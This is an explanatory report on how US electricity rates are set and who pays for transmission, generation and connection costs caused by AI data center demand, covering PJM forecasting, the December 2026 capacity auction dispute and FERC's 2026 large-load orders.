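# Who Pays for Grid Upgrades Driven by AI Data Center Electricity Demand

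## How electricity rates are set and what a large new customer changes

Most Americans have only one utility that can deliver their electricity. The utility adds up its system costs, and a public regulator decides how much of the total it may collect and from which customers. Data centers, buildings full of servers that run AI models and other online services, have made that decision harder. One campus can draw as much power as a small city, and serving it may require new power lines, substations and power plants. If the data center's owner does not pay for them, the utility's other customers or its shareholders will. Regulators call such a customer a large load, which usually means demand of tens of megawatts (MW) or more, though the threshold varies by rule.

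### What a bill pays for

A household pays for power plants, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances, and the distribution network of smaller wires and transformers that brings it to the house. Data centers make little use of the distribution network. They typically connect to the transmission system or just below it, according to *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026), a Berkeley Lab briefing for Montana legislators.

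Partly for that reason, big customers pay less per unit. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) put the average 2025 price at 17.30 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for homes, 13.41 cents for commercial customers and 8.62 cents for industrial ones. A household that used 900 kWh in a month would have paid about $156 at the average price.

Some of the costs behind these prices, mainly fuel and power the utility buys from others, vary with the amount of electricity sold. Most of the rest are fixed. A transmission line, for example, costs about the same to own whether it runs full or half empty. Household rates don't clearly separate the two, because utilities recover much of their fixed cost through the charge per kWh. Large customers usually also pay a demand charge, a price per kilowatt of their monthly peak, which follows fixed costs more closely. *Win-Win Watts* (2026), a paper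 from EPRI, the research institute that utilities fund, describes both kinds of charge.

The total that a utility may collect in a year is its revenue requirement:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is what the utility has invested in equipment now in service, less accumulated depreciation. Suppose the utility builds a $100 million substation, depreciates it over 40 years and is allowed to earn 8% a year on the undepreciated part. In the first year, customers owe $2.5 million for depreciation and $8 million for the return, or $10.5 million before taxes and upkeep. The return shrinks a little each year as the substation depreciates, but over 40 years it totals $164 million, on top of the $100 million the substation cost.

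An investor-owned utility makes its profit on that return. It recovers fuel and most other operating costs without a markup. Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026), a report for the utilities' trade group, finds that recent rate increases in California and the Northeast did little for utility earnings because operating expenses drove the increases. Utilities do earn a return on new equipment, and Cappers says this is why investor-owned utilities want data centers in their territory.

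To raise its rates, a utility opens a rate case, a legal proceeding before the state commission. It presents its costs for a test year, either a recent twelve months adjusted for known changes or a forecast of a coming year. The commission disallows spending it finds imprudent and allows a return only on equipment it deems "used and useful". Then it divides the allowed total among rate classes, which are groups of customers (such as residential or large power) that pay on the same schedule, and approves charges to collect each class's share. A cost-of-service study calculates how to divide the total, but the commission has a good deal of discretion over the result.

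Investor-owned utilities requested a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review with funding from Google's philanthropic arm. The utilities cited aging wires and preparation for extreme weather as well as new demand, so the total cannot be attributed entirely to data centers.

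### Who decides

Several bodies have authority over these costs. State commissions approve what investor-owned utilities charge their retail customers, while city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives mostly answer to a city or to their own members. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales (sales to utilities and other resellers). In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the transmission system and wholesale market for many utilities under rules that FERC approves. PJM, whose territory spans 13 states and includes Virginia, is the most important of these operators for data centers.

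One data center can involve both federal and state regulators. If it needs a stronger high-voltage line, FERC approves the transmission rate that recovers the cost, and several utilities may share that cost. Each state commission then decides how its own retail customers pay their utility's portion. Neither regulator oversees the whole process, from the cost of the line to the household bill. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that utilities may exploit this gap to spread the cost of data center lines over everyone's bills.

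States differ in who makes decisions about power plants. Where the utility owns its plants, a new plant enters the rate base as a substation does, and customers pay the average cost of all the plants, old and new. In states that have separated generation from the wires, independent companies own the plants and offer their output to a wholesale market, which accepts the lowest bids first. The bid of the last plant needed sets the price for all of them. If an additional data center raises demand enough that the last plant needed bids $55 per megawatt-hour (MWh) instead of $50, every buyer in that hour pays $55. EIA notes that some of these states also let competing retailers sell to customers at market-based prices.

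A data center can raise other customers' bills in two ways, depending on how the state's utilities get their power. Where utilities own power plants, they recover the cost through a rate case, and the state commission can try to assign it to the data center. Where utilities buy power on a wholesale market, everyone who buys at the market price pays more, and the commission has little power to shift the increase to the data center. According to Charles River Associates, Northeastern rates are more sensitive to wholesale prices because utilities there own no generation.

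EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts in its October edition that wholesale electricity prices will rise 11% nationally in 2026, to $52 per MWh, and 41% in PJM. The PJM figure shows how large an increase can reach customers in a state that buys from the market, but it does not measure the effect of data centers, since EIA attributes the national rise mainly to extreme weather.

### The size of the new demand

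According to Rivera Rivota and colleagues, US electricity use grew by only about 0.5% a year between 2005 and 2025. It reached a record 4,195 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) in 2025, according to the Reuters report *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027* (Disavino, 2026). EIA now expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027. The commercial sector, which includes data centers, should grow faster, by 3.7% in 2026, according to the forecast summarized in Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

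For data centers alone the most detailed figures come from Berkeley Lab. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, start from shipments of servers and AI chips, estimate how many are running and how much power each draws, and add cooling and other overheads. They leave out cryptocurrency mining. Their results:

| | 2024 | 2030, central case | 2030, full range |
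|---|---|---|---|
| Data center use | 192 TWh | 649 TWh | 521 to 843 TWh |
| Share of US electricity | 4.7% | 11.8% | 9.5% to 15.3% |

By these numbers, data centers account for about a third of the growth in national demand from 2024 to 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, which is 60% above EPRI's earlier scenarios.

Who pays depends less on annual consumption than on the size of the connections, because a utility has to be ready for the most a data center may draw. Smith and colleagues assume that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, since operators build in large reserves. On that assumption, consumption of 649 TWh in 2030 requires 148 gigawatts (GW) of connections. The 50% is a rough estimate, and if operators used their connections more fully, the same computing would need a smaller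 grid.

The demand is also concentrated and arrives quickly. Virginia's commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, largely because of data centers, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). Cappers puts the time to add a data center at two to three years and the time to add the grid equipment to serve it at three to eleven, so a utility often has to start spending before the customer has paid its first bill.

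### Why the average rate can fall or rise

A large new customer can lower electricity rates, even though more demand raises the price of most goods, because rates have to cover large fixed costs and the customer adds kWh to spread them over. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) write in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that retail prices depend at least partly on average cost, so a customer who costs less than the average to serve pulls the average down.

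Take a utility with $1 billion a year of fixed cost, sales of 10 TWh and a variable cost of 3 cents per kWh. The fixed cost works out at 10 cents per kWh, and the average rate is 13 cents. Now a 100 MW data center connects and runs at 80% of its capacity around the clock. It uses 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours, or 0.70 TWh a year. The new average rate is

3 cents + ($1 billion + new fixed cost) ÷ 10.70 TWh

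and it stays at 13 cents if the new fixed cost is about $70 million a year. Below that the average falls; above it, the average rises.

| Case | New fixed cost per year | Sales | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | none | 10.00 TWh | 13.0 cents |
| Data center runs at 80% | $50 million | 10.70 TWh | 12.8 cents |
| Data center runs at 80% | $70 million | 10.70 TWh | 13.0 cents |
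| Data center runs at 80% | $90 million | 10.70 TWh | 13.2 cents |
| Data center runs at 50% | $50 million | 10.44 TWh | 13.1 cents |
| Data center never opens | $50 million | 10.00 TWh | 13.5 cents |

The break-even point is the old fixed cost per kWh multiplied by the new kWh, so it depends heavily on the data center's running hours. According to EPRI, most planning puts the load factor of data centers (average demand divided by peak demand) at 70% to 90%, compared with about 55% for the US system as a whole. Utilities hope for steady customers like these. At a load factor of 50%, the figure Smith and colleagues use for connections, a project that would have lowered the average fixed cost per kWh at a higher load factor raises it slightly. The last row shows a stranded cost, where the equipment must still be paid for even though the customer it was built for is not there.

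At the substation's first-year charge of 10.5 cents per dollar invested, $70 million a year would cover roughly $670 million of equipment, before taxes and upkeep. Cappers puts new coal, gas and hydroelectric plants at $1 million to $3 million per MW, so 100 MW of new generation would cost $100 million to $300 million, or about $10 million to $32 million a year. That leaves a fair amount for lines and reserves. But the utility in this example has high fixed costs. A utility with half as much, $500 million on the same sales, would break even at $35 million in new annual costs, and the most expensive of those plants would use up nearly all of it. A large new customer therefore poses a greater risk to rates on low-cost systems than on expensive ones, and EPRI reaches the same conclusion.

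The example also keeps the variable cost at 3 cents. If the additional demand requires running more expensive plants, and that raises the variable cost by even a tenth of a cent for everyone, the break-even point drops by about $11 million, to $59 million.

A utility's existing costs also change. EPRI argues that the right comparison is with future average cost, because many utilities are replacing old plants anyway and a new customer can share that expense. Rivera Rivota and colleagues make a similar point about wires, where most recent spending has gone into refurbishing existing infrastructure. They also point out that new equipment has become more expensive and that federal tax credits for generation are expiring, both of which raise the cost of serving new customers. Watten and colleagues, two of them at EPRI, estimate that data centers lowered average rates modestly between 2015 and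 2024, but they warn that supply constraints could reverse this.

The average rate can fall while other customers' rates rise. In the case with $50 million of new fixed cost, the average fell to 12.8 cents per kWh and the utility's total cost rose to $1,371 million. If the data center negotiates the average industrial price of 8.62 cents, it pays about $60 million. The other $1,311 million falls on the 10 TWh that everyone else buys, which raises their rate to 13.1 cents. Serving the data center added $71 million to the utility's costs ($50 million fixed and $21 million variable), so the data center has to pay at least 10.1 cents per kWh to leave the others no worse off.

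### Who caused the cost, and who benefits

The traditional ratemaking principle for dividing such costs is cost causation, meaning that each customer or class should pay the costs it causes the utility to incur. There are two good arguments for it. It protects existing customers from paying for someone else's project, and it gives new customers a reason to limit the costs they cause, for example by building where the grid has spare capacity.

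On a shared network, it is hard to determine which customer caused an upgrade. If a line has room for ten more customers, the first ten connect at no cost, and the eleventh triggers a new line. The eleventh caused the upgrade in one sense, but so did the ten who used up the spare capacity, and the new line will probably have room for a twelfth.

Under the rival principle, beneficiary-pays, everyone who benefits from a facility pays in proportion to their benefit. This suits equipment that many people use, and it prevents later customers from using equipment that an earlier customer paid for without contributing. But benefits are hard to measure because they depend on forecasts, and almost any new line makes the grid somewhat more reliable for everybody. A utility that wants to put a data center's line into general rates can therefore call it a reliability upgrade. Rivera Rivota and colleagues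 cite a critical report that says utilities frequently do this, but they also acknowledge that it may be hard to show that a given upgrade benefits only one data center.

The terms cause confusion. Rivera Rivota and colleagues apply "beneficiary-pays" to policies that charge the cost of infrastructure to the loads that create the need for it, which is much closer to cost causation. In a rate case, it helps to ask which principle a witness means, because the two can lead to quite different bills.

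Suppose a utility needs a $200 million line to serve a data center, and without the data center it would have spent $80 million to replace an old line along the same route. Under cost causation, the data center pays the additional $120 million and other customers pay the $80 million they would have owed anyway. If the commission instead divides the cost by benefit, measured as each side's share of the power on the line, a data center that takes 40% of the power pays $80 million. The other customers pay $120 million, $40 million more than if the data center had never come. If the data center takes 80%, it pays $160 million and the others save $40 million.

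## Forecasting how much data center demand will arrive

A utility has to start building years before a data center draws much power, so it bases its plans on a forecast of demand. If the forecast is too high, someone has to pay for unneeded equipment, and if it is too low, the region runs short of power and prices rise for everyone.

### From connection request to forecast

Utilities forecast most demand from trends in population, the economy and the weather. That method works poorly for data centers, because a few of them can use more electricity than all of a utility's other customers combined. AES Ohio, which serves the Dayton area, expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its peak demand, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

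Utilities forecast demand from large loads mainly by using the queue, the list of customers that have asked to connect. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab presentation (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), describes four numbers that utilities use to discount the queue: the probability that a project comes online, its average delay, the share of its requested capacity that it will use at peak, and the time it takes to reach full demand (its ramp).

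Suppose a utility has requests for 5,000 MW, all with a 2028 opening date. It drops 1,000 MW as duplicates. It expects developers to build half of the other 4,000 MW and those projects to use 70% of the capacity requested, which leaves 1,400 MW. It also expects the projects to open a year late and reach that level in four equal yearly steps.

| Year | Requested | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5,000 MW | 0 MW |
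| 2029 | 5,000 MW | 350 MW |
| 2030 | 5,000 MW | 700 MW |
| 2031 | 5,000 MW | 1,050 MW |
| 2032 | 5,000 MW | 1,400 MW |

If the utility instead assumes that developers build 70% and use 80%, the 2032 forecast rises 60% to 2,240 MW. At $2 million per MW, the middle of Cappers' range for new plants, the additional 840 MW would cost about $1.7 billion. Customers would owe about $176 million for it in the first year, at the 10.5 cents per dollar used for the substation in the previous section.

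The utility uses the demand forecast to plan power plants and local lines, and the regional grid operator uses the same forecast to plan long-distance lines and to set how much generating capacity the region must buy.

PJM makes its own base forecast and adds the large loads that utilities report. It requests these reports in July, receives them in September and publishes the forecast in January, according to Mooney's *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (2025). PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) lets each utility choose its method. PJM then classifies longer-term projects that lack firm documents as "non-firm" and discounts them according to how likely they are to be completed, Power Magazine reports. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's residential customers, objected that utilities applied widely varying standards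 and that their requests added up to far more than national forecasts of data center growth.

### Why queues overstate demand

A developer comparing sites may file the same project with several utilities. The Altoona Mirror's *Pa power load growth forecast drops slightly* (2026) calls the surplus requests "ghost projects". If a developer requests power for one 500 MW campus from four utilities, their queues will show a total of 2,000 MW. Discounting each request by the chance that it gets built corrects the total only if each utility knows about the other requests. If all four utilities give the project a 60% chance, their forecasts will add up to 1,200 MW for a campus that will use at most 500 MW.

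Other requests come from land developers who have no tenant. Land with a promise of power sells for more, so when applying is cheap, it makes sense to apply and look for a buyer later. Some of these sites do become data centers, which makes the requests hard to reject outright.

Even when a data center project is likely to be completed, the requested capacity exceeds its demand in the early years. The owner requests enough for the finished campus, then opens one building at a time and fills each with servers over months or years. A utility that includes the full request in its forecast from the opening date will build too early, and perhaps too much.

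Investor-owned utilities have limited reason to correct a forecast that is too high, because they profit from what they build and a high forecast supports a larger investment plan.

### The forecasts for PJM and Texas

In 2025 PJM forecast that its peak would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that. The FERC order quotes the figure, but PJM has since published a new forecast, which projects a summer peak of about 222 GW by 2036, an increase of 65.7 GW in ten years (PA Environment Daily, 2026). Kahrl and Frick put the large loads in the new forecast at 39 GW by 2030 and 87 GW by 2040, on a system that now peaks at 154 GW. The 39 GW is an addition to PJM's base forecast, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 30 GW.

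PJM's new forecast is higher in the long run but lower in the near term. PJM cut its figure for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, partly because it vetted data centers more strictly and partly because it changed its assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles.

If data centers in PJM reach a peak of 39 GW by 2030 and run at 80% of that peak, they would use about 273 TWh a year, or 42% of the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for data centers nationwide. That share is possible because PJM includes northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centers in the world, but it would leave less room for the growth that other regions expect.

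In Texas, the utility Oncor had more than 180 GW of large loads in its queue in May 2026, according to Kahrl and Frick. That exceeds both the peak demand of PJM, which serves 67 million people, and the 148 GW of connections that Smith and colleagues' central case implies for every data center in the country in 2030. Most of the queued load can't be built by 2030, so the queue is a poor guide to how much Oncor will have to serve. Georgia Power reports a more useful number, the load that has committed to take service from it, which was more than 15 GW in April.

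### Screens and what they catch

Utilities and grid operators use several screens to separate likely projects from the rest:

| Screen | What it filters out | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Requests that developers file because asking is free | Well-funded speculators, if the deposit is small next to the gain in land value |
| Site control (owning, leasing or holding an option on the land) | Developers still shopping for a location | Landowners without a tenant |
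| Signed contract with money at risk | Projects without a customer or financing | Projects that arrive late or smaller than planned |
| Disclosure of duplicate requests | One project filed with several utilities | Requests under different company names or in another region |
| Discounting by project stage | The share of projects that usually fails at each stage | Errors when past completion rates are a poor guide |

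Contracts help the most, because they also change who pays when the forecast is wrong. AEP Ohio's queue shrank sharply once it asked customers for financial commitments. But few developers sign contracts for demand ten years away, so a forecast that counted only contracts would show almost no growth after the first few years. Such a forecast may be acceptable for buying capacity three years ahead, but it is a poor basis for planning a transmission line that takes a decade. Kahrl and Frick list as an open question how much commitment short-term and long-term forecasts should require.

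PJM is tightening its screening for the forecast it will publish in January 2027. Under rule changes that PJM (2026) presented in June, utilities must now report each customer's location, site control, permits, project stage and financial responsibilities. The changes also address nondisclosure agreements, which make it hard to check projects for duplicates. The process also includes state review and an outside check by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, according to *Third-Party Review Of Large Load Adjustments* (Bobbio, 2026). PJM has started to compare past forecasts with actual demand in its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026). Over time, these comparisons should replace guesses about delay and utilization with measured rates.

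### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

These reforms came too late for PJM's next capacity auction, which uses the older forecast. The auction runs from December 9 to 15, 2026, and pays power plants to be available from June 2029 to May 2030. A higher demand forecast raises both the price and the quantity of capacity bought.

In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel warned in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that PJM would buy capacity to a target that a new forecast two months later might show to be too high. Its main evidence was that Exelon, which owns utilities in Chicago, Philadelphia and Baltimore, had cut its "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW in about seven months. It asked PJM to keep the auction's parameters open to revision.

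PJM had planned to leave new data center demand out of this auction and buy supply for it separately through a "backstop" purchase. It withdrew the plan after FERC rejected a related proposal in October, and the backstop is on hold until spring (Liu 2026, *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*).

On November 18, eight state consumer offices asked PJM's board to seek a delay of the base capacity auction until data centers were removed from the demand forecast. PJM's market monitor, the independent firm that reviews its markets, also called for a delay (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026). The monitor estimated that using the current forecast would add $5 billion to $10 billion to customers' costs (Voltgrid News, *PJM Capacity Auction Delay*, 2026).

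The auction's price floor of $181.91 per MW per day and cap of $337.83 help explain the size of that estimate. If PJM bought 130,000 MW, and taking data centers out of the forecast lowered the price from the cap to the floor, customers would save $155.92 × 365 × 130,000, or $7.4 billion a year. Most of the saving would come from everyone paying a lower price, rather than from PJM buying fewer MW.

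PJM's board refused on November 25 to delay the capacity auction. According to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026), board chair Paula Conboy wrote that the date had stood since November 2024 and that moving it days before the start "would be disruptive to the markets as a whole". PJM also argued that the cap already protects customers, and that buying less capacity would weaken reliability when the last two auctions had fallen short of its standard.

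Two days later the consumer offices of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction, keep the price limits, and have PJM buy capacity for large data centers separately. They argued that the cap limits the price per MW but not the number of MW, and that PJM would still have two and a half years to hold the auction. They also warned that FERC might be unable to undo the results. PJM replied on November 30 that data center demand is uncertain in the same way as other things it forecasts, and that an emergency proceeding was the wrong place for such a "sweeping change".

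PJM's complaint about timing is partly fair, but Maryland had raised the problem three months earlier. There is also precedent for a delay. In October 2024, after environmental and consumer groups challenged its rules, PJM itself asked FERC to postpone several auctions by about six months (PJM 2024).

The reliability argument is harder to settle because it depends on the disputed forecast. The last auction fell 6,831 MW short of a requirement that PJM calculates from forecast demand. If the forecast was about 7 GW too high, that error explains most of the shortfall. Exelon cut its forecast by 7 GW, though the cut covers projects due in different years and PJM may not have counted them all. The advocates' evidence supports trimming the forecast, but they asked for more than that. Many of the data centers will open, and with the backstop on hold, nobody has arranged to buy capacity for them.

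FERC set a December 17 deadline for responses, two days after bidding closes, and refused requests from both sides to change it. As of December 4, it had not ruled on the delay. Unless it acts first, the auction will go ahead with data centers in the forecast. Results are due December 22, according to Liu.

### Building too much and building too little

The utility in the earlier example might see 1,400 MW or 2,240 MW of data center demand. If it builds for the larger number and the smaller one arrives, it has 840 MW of surplus plants, which cost about $176 million in the first year. Spread over the 10 TWh that its other customers buy, that is 1.8 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month for a household using 900 kWh. Selling the surplus power would recover part of this cost. The charge declines slowly over 40 years unless another customer uses the surplus.

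If the utility builds for 1,400 MW and 2,240 MW arrives, it has to buy the missing 840 MW. At PJM's price cap, that costs about $104 million a year, and the data centers that arrived help pay for it. In this example, building too little costs less than building too much, and the utility can make up the shortfall in a few years by building more.

That holds only while someone has spare capacity to sell. In PJM, two auctions in a row have cleared more than 6,600 MW short, and about 15 GW of power plants have retired since 2022, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's reliability standard allows one loss-of-load event in ten years, and every MW of shortfall makes outages more likely. Engineers tend to prefer some surplus because refunds can't undo the damage from an outage.

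Consumer advocates stress the opposite risk, that households will pay for a surplus they didn't ask for. Maryland's advocate estimated that PJM's original backstop plan could have exposed customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). An ordinary auction commits customers for one year at a time, so an expensive mistake there doesn't last long.

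Who bears a power shortage depends on whether new customers have to wait for supply. In January, PJM's board declined to restrict new loads or create a separate queue for them (PJM 2026), so a data center could connect before there was enough generation to serve it, and all customers would share any shortage. If new data centers had to wait, or cut their use when power ran short, a utility could plan on a lower forecast with less risk to households.

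The Energy Department has suggested a way to limit the harm when a demand forecast is too high. It urged PJM to track continuously whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled", Howland (2026) reported in October (*DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). PJM could then charge the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it, including those whose data centers never opened.

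## Charging for the connection and for new transmission lines

The cost of the wires and substations that serve a data center has three parts, each with its own rules on who pays.

| Layer | What it includes | Who usually pays | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | The data center's substation and the spur line that joins it to the grid | The data center, though PJM utilities often pool the cost | State commission, or FERC if the equipment counts as transmission |
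| Network upgrades near the site | Stronger lines and larger transformers on the shared system | Everyone in the utility's transmission zone | FERC |
| Regional lines | Long-distance lines that serve several utilities | Customers in many zones | FERC, through the regional grid operator's tariff |

A transmission zone is the area, usually one utility's territory, where every buyer of transmission pays the same rate.

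### From the spur line to the regional grid

Only one customer uses a spur line, so it is easy to charge that customer for it. Charging the data center is harder when the utility cuts a new substation into an existing line, because power for other customers then flows through the substation too. The substation counts as part of the network, even if nobody would have built it without the data center, and the utility can put its cost into general transmission rates.

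Who pays for network upgrades in PJM depends on how the request is made. FERC's June 2026 order to PJM describes two routes. A customer that applies to PJM for new transmission service pays 100% of the cost of upgrades that PJM would not have needed "but for" the request, less any benefits the upgrades bring. A utility that already takes service from PJM can skip that application when it gains a data center. It notifies PJM of the added load, plans the upgrades itself and lists them as "supplemental projects". PJM checks only that they don't harm the wider system, and the cost goes into the zone's rate. A data center that buys power from its local utility therefore doesn't face the full-cost charge.

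PJM, which plans the regional lines, divides half the cost of the largest ones by each zone's share of peak load and the other half by an estimate of how much each zone uses the line. It updates the shares every year. If a line costs $100 million a year, a zone with 5% of the load and 10% of the use pays $7.5 million. A zone full of data centers, with 15% of the load and 60% of the use, pays $37.5 million, and the other zones share the remaining $55 million.

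Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's electric cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, mostly from data centers, led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is $1.2 million per MW, within the range that Cappers gives for new power plants.

### Paying up front or through rates

The simplest way to charge a data center for its connection is to make it pay for construction, a payment utilities call a contribution in aid of construction. If a data center pays for a $60 million connection, the cost never enters the rate base, and other customers owe nothing for it even if the data center closes. If the utility pays, its customers owe $6.3 million in the first year, at the 10.5 cents per dollar used earlier, and $158 million over 40 years. An investor-owned utility earns no return on equipment the customer paid for, so it has a reason to prefer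 pooling.

Some utilities refund part of the connection payment as they collect revenue from the customer. For example, a utility might refund $6 million for each year, during the first ten, in which the data center uses at least 80% of its contracted demand. A data center that does so in seven of those years gets back $42 million and pays a net $18 million for its connection. The utility then adds the $42 million to its rate base, so the refunds gradually turn part of a direct charge into a pooled one. Other customers are no worse off if the data center's bills exceed the cost of serving it by at least the cost of the refunds. A utility can also estimate the revenue in advance and reduce the initial payment, but then other customers bear the loss if the data center opens late or is smaller than planned.

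Direct assignment creates a problem when equipment can serve more than one customer. A developer that needs 400 MW may have to pay $100 million for a line that can carry 1,000 MW, because building a smaller one would be wasteful. If a second data center later takes the other 600 MW, a rule should require it to repay the first developer $60 million. Without such a rule, the second data center uses the line for free, and developers will wait for someone else to go first. Even with the rule, the first developer bears the whole cost if no other customer connects.

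A data center can also pay twice, once for its own upgrades and again through a transmission rate that includes the cost of everyone else's. FERC has traditionally addressed this by letting a utility charge a transmission customer the average rate or the cost of the customer's upgrades, whichever is higher, but not both. In a concurrence on an earlier Duke Energy agreement, Commissioner Judy Chang wrote that this policy is meant to hold a utility's existing customers harmless, give other transmission customers the lowest reasonable cost-based price, and keep transmission owners from collecting monopoly profits.

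### The $4.3 billion study

The best-known estimate of pooled connection costs comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Its *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) puts the total at $4.3 billion for projects that utilities in seven PJM states (Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia) had approved in 2024. Mike Jacobs, an energy manager at the group, identified the projects that connect data centers in the utilities' filings on local transmission, then traced their costs into PJM's regional plan.

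The total covers equipment that connects data centers directly, often including transformers on the data center's land. Many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*. A customer would normally pay for this equipment itself. Data Center Frontier's *Study Finds $4B in Data Center Grid Costs Shifted to Consumers* explains that utilities had classed it as ordinary transmission, which spread its cost over everyone in the zone. Jacobs (2025) later added $3 billion for 2025.

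The $4.3 billion is the cost of the projects, which customers pay off over decades. At 15.5 cents per dollar, the rate in a Maryland example described below, the first year would cost about $670 million. Data centers pay part of that, because they pay the zone's transmission rate like everyone else. The $4.3 billion figure also depends on how well the utilities described their projects, and E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers* notes that they reported limited information.

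Utilities can argue that they followed rules FERC had approved. The study largely supports this, since it attributes the problem to rules that did not anticipate single customers with such high demand. Utilities can also argue that data centers' transmission payments help cover the cost of the existing grid, and that the $4.3 billion leaves those payments out. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as a net loss to households, but it does not explain why the cost of a transformer on a data center's land should go into general rates.

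Whether a data center's payments cover the cost of its new lines depends on the price of transmission in its zone. The Maryland Office of People’s Counsel's *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify ‘show cause’ order* (2026) describes a filing that gives the example of a data center that adds 200 MW to peak demand and requires $232 million of transmission, which costs $36 million in the first year. Under PJM's rules, other customers pay $15 million of that, or 42%.

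Under this split, the data center would pay about $21 million a year, or $105,000 per MW, but covering its own lines would take $180,000 per MW. Its payment can support about $135 million of new equipment, or roughly $680,000 per MW, before other customers' charges rise. If the same data center needed only $50 million of new lines, they would cost about $8 million a year, and other customers would pay about $13 million less. Whether pooling helps or hurts households therefore depends on how much room the grid has. The $1.2 million per MW in Buckeye's figures suggests that Dominion's zone has little, although that sum includes regional lines, whose cost PJM divides differently.

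### From a 100% charge to the June 2026 orders

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC require large loads to pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades needed to connect them. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules to FERC, an independent commission. The proposal covered loads of 20 MW or more and asked for a final rule by the end of April 2026, according to Maize's *DOE wants FERC to take over large data center grid connections*. FERC was free to adopt different principles, as Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025) notes.

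State regulators objected more to the proposal's federal reach than to making data centers pay. Their association, NARUC, asked FERC to state plainly that it was not claiming authority over retail sales or overriding state decisions on retail service. Other commenters disagreed about the threshold, with suggestions ranging from 20 MW to 300 MW, according to CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*

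On June 18, 2026, instead of writing a national rule, FERC issued "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates: PJM, MISO in the Midwest, SPP in the central plains, and the operators in California, New England and New York (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, 2026). Each operator had 60 days to justify its existing tariff or propose a better one. FERC's findings are preliminary, and the orders leave room for agreements that customers have already signed or nearly finished. RMI, an energy research group, notes that other utilities need not respond, though FERC encouraged them to. The orders therefore do not cover most of the Southeast, where utilities run their own grids.

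The order to PJM defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant. On cost, it calls for public information on what large loads cost the grid and a contract that makes someone pay if the expected demand doesn't arrive.

PJM already lists its projects and their costs online and marks some as driven by load growth, but the list doesn't show which ones serve large loads. FERC wants PJM to post a public, searchable list of the planned upgrades for each request, with cost estimates. The new list would cover only upgrades that utilities plan locally, which are the ones Jacobs had to search filings to find. State regulators had asked for such data. The chair of Iowa's utility regulator told a federal-state meeting in February that if regulators can't see what drives a cost,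 "we can't assign the cost to the causer".

### The cost recovery agreement

The contract is a standard cost recovery agreement between PJM, the transmission owner and the party that buys transmission service for the data center, usually its electricity supplier. The supplier promises a minimum contribution toward the transmission owner's revenue requirement. FERC would base the minimum on the megawatts requested, since planners use that number to decide which upgrades to build. The supplier must also post security, such as a letter of credit, and may count toward it any security the data center has already posted under a retail contract. The transmission owner credits what it receives against its revenue requirement, which lowers the rate for everyone who uses its lines.

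State tariffs lack the crediting step. A state commission can make a data center pay a minimum bill, but the money goes to the data center's own utility. Cooperatives and city-owned utilities often use the same transmission lines, and they pay the zone's rate whether or not the data center opens.

In this example, a zone has a transmission revenue requirement of $500 million and a peak of 5,000 MW, so the rate is $100,000 per MW. The local utility's customers account for 4,000 MW of the peak and a cooperative's members for 1,000 MW. The utility builds lines that cost $36 million a year for a 200 MW data center. The table shows what each group pays toward that $36 million, assuming the utility passes its charges and receipts through to its customers.

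| Case ($ million a year) | Data center | Utility's other customers | Cooperative's members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at 200 MW | 20.6 | 12.3 | 3.1 |
| Never opens, no protection | 0 | 28.8 | 7.2 |
| Never opens, minimum bill under a state tariff | 20.6 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
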